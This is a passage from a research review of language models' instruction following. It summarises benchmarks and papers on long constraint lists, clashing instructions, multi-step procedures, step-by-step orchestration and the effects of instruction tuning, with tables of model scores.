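The second remedy had the model check and revise its own response. Overall, this let models handle one or two more constraints. Strict success rose by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 points for GPT-5.5, but did not change for Claude 4.7 Opus.

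The third remedy was to generate five responses and count the prompt as a success if any of them met every constraint. This also gained one or two constraints. If attempts were independent, a model that succeeded 20% of the time would succeed at least once in five attempts 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). If it always succeeded on the same fifth of prompts and failed on the rest, five attempts would be no better than one. The results fell between these extremes. Each model's largest improvement was 22 to 24 points, while independence would predict 51 to 54. The five responses almost always differed in wording, but the models tended to fail the same prompts again.

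Retries also need a reliable way to pick out the successful response, which is hard to find for soft constraints such as tone.

### Does the order of the list matter?

*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) presents the MOSAIC benchmark, whose constraints are closer to business writing. Seven models wrote marketing emails, product reviews, FAQ entries and internal memos for products such as a credit card or a meditation app. Each of the 4,000 prompts had 1 to 20 constraints from a pool of 21. Programs checked 13 of the 21 constraints, and GPT-4o-mini judged the other 8, such as keeping a given tone.

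Compliance varied greatly by type of constraint. All seven models almost always avoided contradictions and wrote with a clear purpose, as a competent marketing email would even if the prompt didn't ask for it. They complied much less often with instructions to hit a set level on a readability formula (42% to 81%) and to avoid unsupported superlatives (66% to 79%).

In prompts with more than 15 constraints, compliance dropped for nearly all the models, especially the two small reasoning models, Qwen3 8B and DeepSeek-R1 8B. Between 7 and 15 constraints, it fluctuated without a clear pattern. Purpura and colleagues averaged the share of constraints met rather than strict success, and they counted a constraint as met if it scored at least 0.5 out of 1. Under that rule, a response can meet the limit on sentence length even if half its sentences are too long. Their results therefore can't be compared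 directly with the 5.7%.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether a constraint's position in the list matters. Purpura and colleagues found that Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models followed constraints near the start of the list more often, while Mixtral, Claude and Gemini models did better on later ones. Vasileva found almost no relationship between position and success. The average correlation was 0.029 in size, and its direction changed from one list length to another.

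Part of the disagreement may come from how MOSAIC measures position. Its score for the first position includes lists of every length, but its score for the twentieth includes only lists of 20 constraints. Suppose models meet 95% of constraints in lists of up to 10 and 85% in longer lists, wherever a constraint appears. If all lengths are equally common, the first position will score 90% and the last ten positions will score 85%. The start of the list will seem to have an advantage even though position has no effect. Vasileva avoided this by comparing positions only within lists of the same length.

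List length less easily explains why Claude, Gemini and Mixtral did better on later constraints, since longer lists should make later positions look worse. These effects may be real even though the Constraint Saturation Evaluation did not find them. Its correlation combines all 15 models, so it will be close to zero if some do better on early constraints and others on later ones. Settling this would require testing each model separately on lists of equal length.

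### When instructions clash

Real prompts can contain contradictory instructions, which the Constraint Saturation Evaluation mostly screens out. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) left them in. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini up to 20 instructions drawn at random from a pool of 22, and a program checked whether the models followed each one.

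| Per-constraint success (%) | 1 instruction | 5 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4 | 82.7 | 62.1 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.9 | 82.3 | 53.5 | 43.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 96.4 | 84.5 | 25.9 | 20.0 |

These figures are for requests for advice. All three models' scores also fell on mathematics and coding tasks as the number of instructions grew, but GPT-5-mini did about as well as Sonnet on code, scoring 44% at 20 instructions.

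The study independently confirms that success on each instruction falls as the list grows, but it overstates how much of the fall is due to the models. Anand and Chattaraj identify 15 pairs of instructions that no response can satisfy, such as "at most 50 words" with "at least 150 words". Every list of 20 contains at least one of these pairs, because leaving out two of the 22 instructions can't remove them all. Strict success at 20 would therefore be zero even for a perfect model. No response to such a list can meet more than 18 instructions, and for most lists the limit is 16.

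Following one instruction can also break many others. Nine of the 15 impossible pairs involve JSON output, which rules out section headers, bullet points and a closing summary line. In one example with eight instructions, GPT-5-mini produced valid JSON but failed four of the other instructions. A model that prioritizes the JSON instruction in a long list will therefore score much worse than one that ignores it.

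Of the 216 instruction pairs that a response could satisfy, Sonnet failed 26 (about 12%) significantly more often than its success on each instruction alone would predict. The exact share is uncertain because 12% falls outside the confidence interval that Anand and Chattaraj report, 4.6% to 11.6%. One such pair asked for "exactly five bullets" and a section listing at least two assumptions. Sonnet always met each instruction alone and never met both together, although it could have used some of the five bullets for the assumptions. Instructions helped each other in more pairs than they interfered, with 42 pairs in which success on one went with success on the other.

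This helps reconcile the study with the weak correlations in the Constraint Saturation Evaluation. Some combinations interfere strongly, but most do not and some help each other, so the average is close to zero. Screening out contradictory sets also removes many of the strongest conflicts. GPT-5-mini declined the most but had the fewest conflicting pairs, so Anand and Chattaraj attribute its decline mainly to the number of instructions.

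MOSAIC shows a milder conflict between instructions. In five of the seven models tested, responses that used the required keywords were less likely to reach the target reading level, with correlations between −0.28 and −0.34. A keyword such as "noise cancellation" makes a text score as harder to read, although a writer could compensate with shorter sentences elsewhere.

Models also consistently favor certain instructions when they can't obey both. Vasileva gave them contradictory prompts, such as one that required certain words and banned a letter in those words. The models included the words 73% to 100% of the time and avoided the letter at most 7% of the time. When a prompt both banned digits and required numbers written as digits, they usually obeyed the ban. It would be better for developers to state which instruction takes priority if it matters to them.

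Anand and Chattaraj tested one such remedy. Before the task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote the list of instructions once, grouping related ones, merging overlaps and stating which should take priority in a conflict. Across lists of 8 to 20 instructions, this raised per-instruction success by 11.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but did not reliably change it for Sonnet. Padding the list with extra text or just reordering it did little for the two weaker models.

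Rewriting the prompt differs from the planning that failed in the Constraint Saturation Evaluation because it changes the instructions and can resolve contradictions between them. But even with the rewritten prompt, GPT-5-mini met only 32% of instructions in lists of 20. Anand and Chattaraj didn't compare the rewritten prompt with one that a skilled person had written.

### Where the newest models stand

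GPT-5.5, the strongest model in these experiments, is several releases behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The best recent evidence comes from leaderboards, which cover close predecessors of the newest models but do not show how performance changes as the number of constraints grows.

ComplexConstraints, one of the data company Surge AI's benchmarks for professional work, includes constraints that depend on others, apply only under certain conditions or must be inferred from context. GPT-6 Astra leads with 70.8%, then Gemini 4 Argon with 70.3% and GPT-6.1 Sol with 70.1%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 67.2%. The top three scores are so close that their order means little, but all three are about 30 percentage points short of a perfect score.

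Scores are lower on HANDBOOK.md Agents, in which a model must do office tasks while following a company handbook of about 100 pages. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Surge AI's ranking with 52.3%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 47.7% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 47.1%. Gemini 4 Argon scores 36.6%, although it almost ties for first place on ComplexConstraints. The tasks also require finding the relevant rule and using software tools, so a low score does not always mean the model ignored an instruction.

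Grok 4.3 leads IFBench, Pyatkin and colleagues' test of unfamiliar constraints, with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 at 82.9%, according to Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% in 2025, so models have improved greatly on short lists of constraints. But Grok 4.3 is older than the Grok 4.7 on Surge AI's leaderboards, and the top three include no GPT-6 or Gemini 4 model.

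Neither Surge AI nor Artificial Analysis names GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 among the leaders on these three tests. Their predecessors' scores make it unlikely that either model follows complicated instructions perfectly. It is unknown whether their strict success rates still fall below half at seven constraints. Finding out would require running both models on the Constraint Saturation Evaluation with enough tokens to finish their answers.

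## What happens when the instructions are steps of a long procedure?

Following a procedure takes more than meeting a list of constraints, because a model must also keep track of earlier results, take the steps in order and stop in the right place. Most research on this uses arithmetic and puzzles, because a program can work out the right result of every step.

### A short procedure worked by hand

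Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave 15 open models arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps. The models range from 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters. Each procedure starts with two numbers, *x* and *y*, and every step adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two earlier values. With *x* = 8 and *y* = 7, one of the shortest goes like this:

| Step | Instruction | Result |
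|---|---|---|
| Start | S1 = *x*, S2 = *y* | 8 and 7 |
| 1 | S3 = S1 + S2 | 15 |
| 2 | S4 = S3 − S2 | 8 |
| 3 | S5 = S4 − S2 | 1 |
| 4 | S6 = S4 − S2 | 1 |
| 5 | S7 = S2 + S5 | 8 |

The right answer is the last value, 8, and both Mistral 7B and OLMo 3 7B could do the arithmetic to reach it. Mistral 7B first answered 12, worked through all the steps correctly to reach 8, and then answered 12 again. OLMo 3 7B answered 42 when it showed no working and 8 when it worked through the steps.

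On average, models' first answers were right for 63% of 5-step procedures and 20% of 95-step ones. Models almost never recovered from a wrong first answer. Counting a right answer anywhere in the output raised accuracy by only about 0.03 points. Accuracy fell by a further 23.85 points when steps could refer to values from up to seven steps back instead of only the previous step.

We can't work out from these averages how often a model gets a single step right. If every step succeeded equally often, 63% over 5 steps would mean about 91% per step, and a 95-step procedure would succeed about once in 6,500 attempts, but the actual rate was one in five. The average mixes strong models with weak ones, and some failures have little to do with length. Some steps also don't affect the answer. In the example, no later step uses S6, so a mistake there wouldn't change the result.

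Many failures on long procedures were missing answers rather than wrong sums. Between 5 and 95 steps, the share of outputs with an answer in the required tags fell by about 25 points, which could explain up to that much of the 43-point drop in accuracy. Models also skipped more steps as procedures grew. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the share of outputs with exactly the right number of steps fell by 57 points. Panda and colleagues counted steps by searching for the word "Step" followed by a number, which would miss steps labelled another way, but they doubt that this explains such a steady trend.

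Some models answered early. The open model gpt-oss-120b often gave its answer without showing any steps, yet it had the highest accuracy, so an early answer does not always mean the model carried out the procedure badly. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it included instructions both to show all intermediate steps and to output only the tagged answer. Other models wrote out every step, answered, and then kept writing at length.

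| Model | Parameters | Accuracy, all lengths (%) | Fall in tagged answers, 5 to 95 steps (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 60.0 | 13.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 685 billion | 56.6 | 12.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.1 trillion | 56.3 | 12.1 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 4 billion | 38.6 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 19.7 | 60.8 |
| Sarvam 30B | 30 billion | 12.1 | 51.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 billion | 1.5 | 15.3 |

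Some of the arithmetic was hard. Accuracy was about 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. Repeated multiplication produced values as large as 10¹⁹⁰, and answers had to match the reference to three decimal places. Part of the drop in accuracy on longer procedures is therefore due to harder arithmetic, although accuracy also fell with length in the other settings.

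Panda and colleagues did not test commercial frontier models, and they do not claim to have found the cause of the decline.

### Supplying the plan and the facts

A model can fail a long task because it chooses the wrong next step, lacks a fact, or carries out a step wrongly. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) isolates the third cause with a task in which the user chooses each step and the prompt supplies the facts. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of a set of five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the user sends a word, and the model must look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. If the user sends "river" (14), "chair" (−30) and "lemon" (9) in successive turns, the correct replies are 14, −16 and −7.

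Sinha and colleagues first tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to reply without reasoning beforehand. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3 32B, had made a mistake by turn 15 in more than half of its runs. If its success rate had been constant, it would have been at most about 95.5% per turn, well below its near-perfect start. Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones, even when both did the first step almost perfectly.

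A test of single steps can therefore hide large differences. By the compounding rule, cutting failures from 1% of steps to 0.1% makes the feasible task about ten times as long. Each doubling also takes a smaller gain in per-step accuracy than the one before. Going from 8 to 16 steps requires raising accuracy from 91.7% to 95.8%, but going from 16 to 32 requires raising it only to 97.9%. Sinha and colleagues argue that progress can look slow on short tests while the length of task that models can finish grows exponentially.

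That calculation assumes a constant success rate, but in Sinha and colleagues' experiments the rate fell as the task went on. To find out why, they replaced a model's earlier replies with invented ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured how often the model handled turn 100 correctly. The model did worse as the share of errors rose. Turn 100 counted as correct if the model updated the previous total properly, even if that total was wrong, so errors carried forward in the total don't explain the decline. They call the effect self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to predict likely text tends to continue the pattern of the conversation, so earlier errors make another more likely.

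Making models larger solved only part of the problem. With an error-free history, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model were almost perfect at turn 100, so conversation length alone no longer lowered their accuracy. But their accuracy still fell when the history contained more errors.

Reasoning before each reply removed the effect in Qwen3 models, even when every earlier reply was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning rewards success at the task instead of a likely continuation. It may also be because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn afresh. For models that don't reason, hiding all but the most recent turns also helped, but this works only when the latest total contains everything the model needs. Asking models to check their earlier answers gave mixed results.

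Reasoning also greatly increased how many steps a model could carry out within a single reply. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not add more than six numbers with 80% accuracy. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. GPT-5's result implies about one failure in 10,000 steps. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may well do better. Adding a list of numbers is also easier than most procedures, because the order doesn't matter.

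Self-conditioning is harder to measure in realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read failed attempts by AI agents on three benchmarks, which included shopping on a website and doing tasks in a simulated household. They judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. In one such failure, the agent kept rewording a search and paging through irrelevant results. They acknowledge that these judgments are subjective.

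### The dispute over supplied algorithms

Sinha and colleagues were responding in part to *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a much-debated Apple paper that tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves for *n* disks, or 255 for eight disks and 1,023 for ten. Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved small versions, but their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

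Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same problem size. They found this striking because finding a method should take more effort than applying one, and they concluded that the models are limited in following logical steps.

Critics objected that solutions to the largest puzzles did not fit within the output limit. A 15-disk solution has 32,767 moves. At about ten tokens per move, listing them would take over 300,000 tokens, but Shojaee and colleagues allowed 64,000. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did very well on 15 disks when the prompt asked for a short program that prints the moves. That test was preliminary, and it shows only that the models knew the algorithm, since a computer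 would carry out the steps.

The objection about length does not explain the failures on smaller puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper to leave out puzzles with more than 12 disks. They pointed out that with eight disks, models typically made their first mistake around move 40 of 255, long before they could run out of space. They got the same result with a second puzzle, Checker Jumping, where models failed on solutions of only 24 moves and the algorithm again did not help.

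Critics were right about another puzzle, River Crossing, in which pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) notes that some of the versions Apple tested had no solution, so no model could have passed them. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the versions with six or more pairs, and replied that models already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. But they did not give the models an algorithm for River Crossing, so the models may have failed because they could not find a plan.

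Sinha and colleagues accept that the models fail on the Tower of Hanoi, but take the many correct moves at the start as a sign that the models know the plan and make mistakes while carrying it out. Random mistakes don't fully explain the failures, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but made its first error before move 50 with twelve. If each move carried the same small risk of error, the first error should come at about the same point in both. Models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which the models' accuracy collapsed, so they may have attempted the largest puzzles less thoroughly.

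### The same steps in a different order

Another way to separate the steps from the procedure is to keep the steps the same and change only their order. *RIFT* (Jaffe, Reicin and Choi, 2026) does this with reworded questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. A linear prompt takes the model through the questions in sequence, while a jumping prompt sends it back and forth between the same questions, for example from the first to the fourth and then to the second.

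*Stress Testing Instruction Following in Large Language Models* (Reicin, 2026), an honors thesis that extends this work, reports 10,000 evaluations of six open models. Jumping reduced accuracy by up to 72% relative to the baseline. About 33% to 60% of failures came from breaking the order rather than not knowing the answer. The questions had not changed, so the difficulty of the individual steps cannot explain the drop.

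Reicin then tried to improve performance in the jumping condition with better prompts, testing each on up to 300 questions. Prompts that spelled out the structure raised the share of required steps that models attempted from about 21% to 90%. Accuracy rose only from about 2% to 22%, so models still got most steps wrong even when they attempted nearly all of them.

Models also did about 17% better when they wrote out the route themselves than when the prompt supplied one in the same format. As with Apple's puzzles, giving a model a correct plan did not ensure that it would follow it. Few users would scatter 300 questions at random, but a business procedure with branches, such as "if there is no receipt, go to step 9", also requires a model to jump to the right place.

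### Handing over one step at a time

If models do each step worse as part of a long chain, it should help to give them one step at a time and have an ordinary program keep track of the rest. *Large Language Model Programs* (Schlag, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2023) proposed an early version of this, in which a program stored the current state and showed the model only what it needed for each step. On a question-answering task, this gave a 6.4% improvement over having the model reason within a single prompt, without further training.

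Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took the idea to an extreme with a system called MAKER, which solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, a task of 1,048,575 moves, without error. MAKER used gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly small model that does not reason at length before answering. For each move, the program made a fresh call to the model and gave it the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position, and the program passed both to the next call.

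In short replies, the model made an error on roughly one step in 1,000. Without correction, it would have made about 1,000 errors over the whole puzzle. MAKER therefore asked for several answers at each step and accepted one only when it was three votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers are the same (the worst case), the right one wins with probability

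$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{3}}$$

With *p* = 0.999, the vote is wrong about once in a billion steps, so the chance of any error in a million steps is about one in a thousand.

Voting works only if repeated attempts fail on different steps. In a trial of 10,000 steps, two runs of the model never failed on the same one. In the full puzzle, a few steps were harder to settle, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. MAKER also discarded replies that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because they were more likely to contain a wrong move. Discarding them helped mainly by removing cases in which several answers to the same step were wrong. A format error was thus a warning sign that the model had become confused about the task itself.

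Voting helped much less in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, where it barely extended how long a Gemma model could keep its running total. This may be because the Gemma model answered each time without reasoning and with the whole conversation in its context, including any earlier errors, while each MAKER call started from a single clean position.

On the Tower of Hanoi, most failures seem to come from the length of the chain rather than the difficulty of each step. The reasoning models in Apple's study typically failed within about 40 moves on an eight-disk puzzle, while a smaller model made about one error per 1,000 moves when given one move at a time. The models and prompts differed, so the comparison is rough. But Meyerson and colleagues also found that the error rate per step stayed nearly constant as they added disks, as we would expect if the failures come from the growing record of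 earlier work rather than from harder moves. Single-step errors still matter, because even a rate of one in 1,000 would ruin a million-step task without voting.

The Tower of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. At each step, the model needs to know only the position of the disks and the last move, and the steps are nearly identical. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that some important tasks may be hard to divide this way.

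### Business procedures

In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) tested the idea on written business procedures, such as classifying dangerous goods or handling customer complaints. Four open models received each procedure either all at once in the prompt or one step at a time from a program that waited for a report on each step before releasing the next. The comparison covers 15,475 trials in 13 areas of business, 12 of which count toward the results below. A model "adhered" to the procedure if it used at least half of the software tools the task called for.

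| | Adherence, whole (%) | Adherence, stepwise (%) | Correct and adherent, whole (%) | Correct and adherent, stepwise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76 | 95 | 61.0 | 67.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86 | 97 | 78.6 | 79.0 |
| GLM 5 | 92 | 99 | 84.8 | 82.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95 | 99 | 85.5 | 83.8 |

Delivering the procedure step by step made all four models follow it more closely, but only the smallest model got more answers right by following it. Across all correct answers, including those reached without following the procedure, the three larger models lost 2.5 to 4.7 points, and the smallest model's gain shrank to 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

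Some of the lost answers were correct even though the model had not done enough of the prescribed checks. On a task that involved checking a business's identity, this was true of between 31% and 49% of each model's correct answers when the model had the whole procedure. An accuracy score would not reveal this, but a bank that must prove it carried out the checks could not use those answers.

However, the measure of adherence is lenient. When Schabert and Peters required models to use every expected tool, giving the steps one at a time lowered adherence from 87% to 84% for GLM 5 and from 89% to 83% for Kimi K2.5. They caution that they had no reliable list of the tools each task actually needed. The stepwise prompts also contained extra guidance, such as how to treat an empty result, so the gains may not come entirely from seeing one step at a time.

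Results also depended on the structure of the procedure. Delivering the steps one at a time raised the average score by 40 points on detecting faked web traffic, where models had often ignored the procedure. It lowered the score by 22 points on classifying videos, where the procedure branches and a model benefits from looking ahead.

For a stronger model, outside control can do more harm than good. Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*, compared two ways of running Claude Sonnet 4.5 in simulated customer conversations. The model either had the entire procedure in its prompt or received the instructions for one stage at a time from a program. Each figure in the table covers 200 conversations.

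| Failed conversations (%) | Whole procedure in prompt | One stage at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Travel booking (14 stages) | 11.5 | 24 |
| Technical support (14 stages) | 0.5 | 9 |
| Insurance claims (55 stages) | 5 | 17 |

A Claude model judged the conversations, but GPT-4.1 also scored the whole-procedure version higher for completing the task, keeping to the facts and staying consistent. A conversation counts as a failure in the table if the Claude judge scored it 3 or lower out of 5 for following the procedure to one of its end points.

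The result does not contradict MAKER, because the outside program here relied on the language model to choose a path at each branch. A wrong choice could skip a phase or make the conversation loop. In MAKER, the order of steps was fixed, and the program only had to pass along the position of the disks.

Newer models seem to need less help managing a whole workflow. *AgentOrch* (2026) compares models that plan an entire business workflow in advance with the same models acting one step at a time and seeing each result before the next step. Every model was more accurate working step by step, but the gap was about 79% smaller for the strongest recent model than for early ones, and most of the narrowing came in the latest generation. The models chose the steps themselves, so part of the remaining gap may come from planning without seeing results rather than from failing to follow a procedure.

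## What does ordinary instruction tuning teach, and what does it leave unfixed?

Nearly all the models in these experiments were already instruction-tuned, and they still dropped constraints and skipped steps. Instruction tuning makes a model answer requests, but its training objective puts very little weight on the single detail that can decide whether a response passes a strict check.

### What the objective rewards

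In supervised fine-tuning on *k* pairs of instructions and responses, the training process adjusts the model to minimize this loss:

$$-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p(\text{response}_i \mid \text{instruction}_i)$$

The instruction tuning loss is low when the model gives the example responses a high probability. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. A token gets no extra weight in this sum when it determines whether the response meets a constraint.

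Suppose an instruction bans commas, the example response has 200 tokens, and a comma would be natural in ten places. A model that gives a comma a 10% chance in each place will break the ban in about 65% of its responses (1 − 0.9¹⁰). But on the example response, the probability it gives to commas adds only about 1 to the total loss (−10 ln 0.9). If the loss averages 1 per token, the total is 200, so learning to avoid commas completely would lower the total by about half a percent while raising strict success from 35% to 100%.

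Few training examples include a ban on commas. A typical instruction asks for a recipe or an explanation and sets few exact constraints, and good responses to it contain many commas.

Early instruction tuning succeeded on broader measures than strict compliance. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on over 60 datasets rewritten as instructions. The tuned model, FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when tested on types of task that were not in the training data and when neither model was given worked examples. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

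### Following instructions without training on them

Instruction tuning may not be what teaches a model to connect an instruction with a suitable response. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter base models, Llama 2 and OLMo, on 1,030 responses, such as recipes and travel plans, with the instructions deleted. Hewitt expected this to produce nonsense, according to a web summary of the paper.

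Models trained on responses alone answered requests almost as well as models tuned on the full pairs. A language model compared their responses, and the win rates were adjusted for length, with 50% meaning equal quality. Training on responses alone raised Llama's win rate from 2.4% to 43.3% and OLMo's from 4.7% to 43.7%. An earlier study, *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (2023), removed either the task description or the worked example from the training instructions, and performance fell less than expected.

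Restated questions in the responses, which would let the model infer the missing instructions, don't seem to fully explain this result. Fewer than 10% of the responses contained one, and OLMo's win rate was still 43.3% after Hewitt and colleagues removed most of them.

A better explanation is that the base models could already match responses to instructions. Hewitt and colleagues measured how often a model gave a higher probability to the right response to an instruction than to a good response to a different instruction. Base Llama did so 80.4% of the time and tuned Llama 77.4%, while both versions of OLMo scored about 74%. After a request for a tiramisu recipe, a base model can give the recipe a higher probability than a poem, yet give another question a higher probability than either.

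Hewitt and colleagues then trained the models on one narrow task at a time. The table shows these models' win rates against models tuned on the full pairs.

| Training data | Llama 2 7B (%) | OLMo 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| School mathematics problems | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poems | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Short Python programs | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |

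Only training on chess failed, and the models trained on it answered almost everything with a list of moves. A model trained only on poems usually answered factual questions in prose.

Even a few handwritten rules were enough to make base Llama answer requests. At each token, Hewitt and colleagues multiplied the model's probabilities by those from a small set of rules and rescaled the result:

$$p(w \mid x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\; e^{r(w,\,x)}$$

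Here *w* is a possible next token, *x* is the text so far, and *r* is the sum of the rules' scores. The first rule slowly raises the score for ending the response to 15 after 250 tokens, which multiplies the probability of ending it, relative to tokens with a score of zero, by about three million. The second changes the scores of 15 fixed words and symbols, mostly to stop the model from repeating the prompt's formatting or declining to answer. The third subtracts 1.5 from the score of every token already used in the response, which cuts that token's relative probability to about a fifth.

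Llama's win rate was 24.4% with all three rules. Removing any one of them lowered it to between 10.4% and 16.3%. None of the rules depends on what the instruction asks for, so the link between a request and its answer must come from the base model.

Hewitt and colleagues did not measure whether models followed instructions strictly, and their results suggest that good general instruction following needs very little training in strictness. Training on responses alone can't teach a model that "exactly three sentences" rules out four, because the training data leaves out the instructions. The third rule would even make it harder to follow an instruction to use a keyword several times. A judge comparing overall quality may hardly notice either problem.

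The mathematics-trained model used its training format on similar problems but mostly not on other requests. Parts of the format did appear in other responses, such as the "####" and number that end every solution in the training data. Developers who teach a format with narrow data may therefore find that the model doesn't use it everywhere they want, and that it sometimes adds parts of it unasked. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and Llama 2's pretraining data may have included some instructions.

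### Instructions that go against the training

Tuning data can also teach habits that conflict with later instructions. Zhang, Lei, Miao and colleagues (2025) based their benchmark, *Inverse IFEval*, on their experience of preparing such data, in which annotators write correct, well-spelled answers, put advice in lists and add comments to code. Its 1,012 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, test whether models follow instructions to break these conventions.

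One prompt asks for ten pieces of fitness advice without lists or separate paragraphs. Another asks for three sentences with one, two and three typos respectively. Others ask for code without comments, or for an answer based on a passage that wrongly attributes *The Hound of the Baskervilles* to H. G. Wells. Language models grade the responses, and agreed with human experts 98% of the time after the grading prompts were adjusted.

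| Score in English (%) | All eight types | Code without comments | Unusual formatting | Deliberately wrong answers | Faulty questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, high effort | 75.7 | 82.9 | 68.4 | 78.9 | 56.7 |
| Claude 4 Opus, reasoning | 67.2 | 80.1 | 47.5 | 90.3 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning | 54.2 | 79.7 | 57.9 | 58.4 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3 235B, no reasoning | 40.3 | 85.4 | 21.7 | 21.9 | 34.8 |
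| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34.4 | 72.0 | 30.3 | 0.0 | 17.8 |

The non-reasoning version of Qwen3 235B ranked fifth of 15 models on IFEval but fifteenth on this benchmark. As with IFBench, doing well on familiar constraints did not mean doing well on unusual ones. When a reasoning model from ByteDance was told to get only one of five easy questions right, it answered all five correctly.

Some of the low scores are weaker evidence of disobedience. A faulty question might be how many televisions two workshops assemble in 20 days at 36 and 40 a day, with only 1,516 to 1,519 as options. The model should point out that the correct answer, 1,520, is missing. But the prompt doesn't include that instruction, so a model that picks the nearest option has used poor judgment rather than broken an instruction. The grading can also be harsh. One response failed because it used a numbered list after the prompt banned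 "bullet point format".

Some conventions are easier to override than others. Commenting code is standard practice, yet every model scored between 62% and 86% when asked to leave comments out.

*Inverse IFEval* compares only tuned models, so it can't establish that tuning caused the failures. They may come from pretraining, since sentences with exactly three deliberate typos are presumably rare in that data too. To find out what tuning changes, we need to compare tuned models with their base versions.

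### Shorter answers under a trivial ban

In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers to 40 ordinary requests with and without a single added ban, on commas, bullet points or the word "the". Seven tuned models, including Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini, obeyed most of the bans over 90% of the time, but ratings of their answers' comprehensiveness fell by 14% to 48%, depending on the model. In a sample from three of the models, only about half of the factual claims in the original answers remained when a ban was added.

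The tuned models gave up content, not compliance, so a strict checker would pass most of these responses.

Judges preferred the answer written without the ban 77% to 100% of the time for the tuned models, but 45% to 59% of the time, which is close to chance, for three base models. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that tuning ties a model's competence to a narrow style of response. But the comparison is fair only if the base models obeyed the bans about as often as the tuned models did, because a ban doesn't make a model's answers worse if the model ignores it.

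The tuned models could write longer answers under the ban. When Llama 3.1 8B first answered freely and then rewrote its answer without commas or "the", it kept 96% of the original length, compared with 49% when it had to obey the ban from the start. Rewriting raised the figure from 52% to 91% for Mistral 7B and from 13% to 59% for Qwen2.5 7B.

### One answer instead of a distribution

The best evidence that tuning itself does damage comes from a task in which any single answer is acceptable, but answers must vary from one call to the next. Researchers need this variation when they use language models to simulate survey respondents. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30% probability. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the probabilities, it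 answered B every time.

They measured the error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the target and observed shares:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$$

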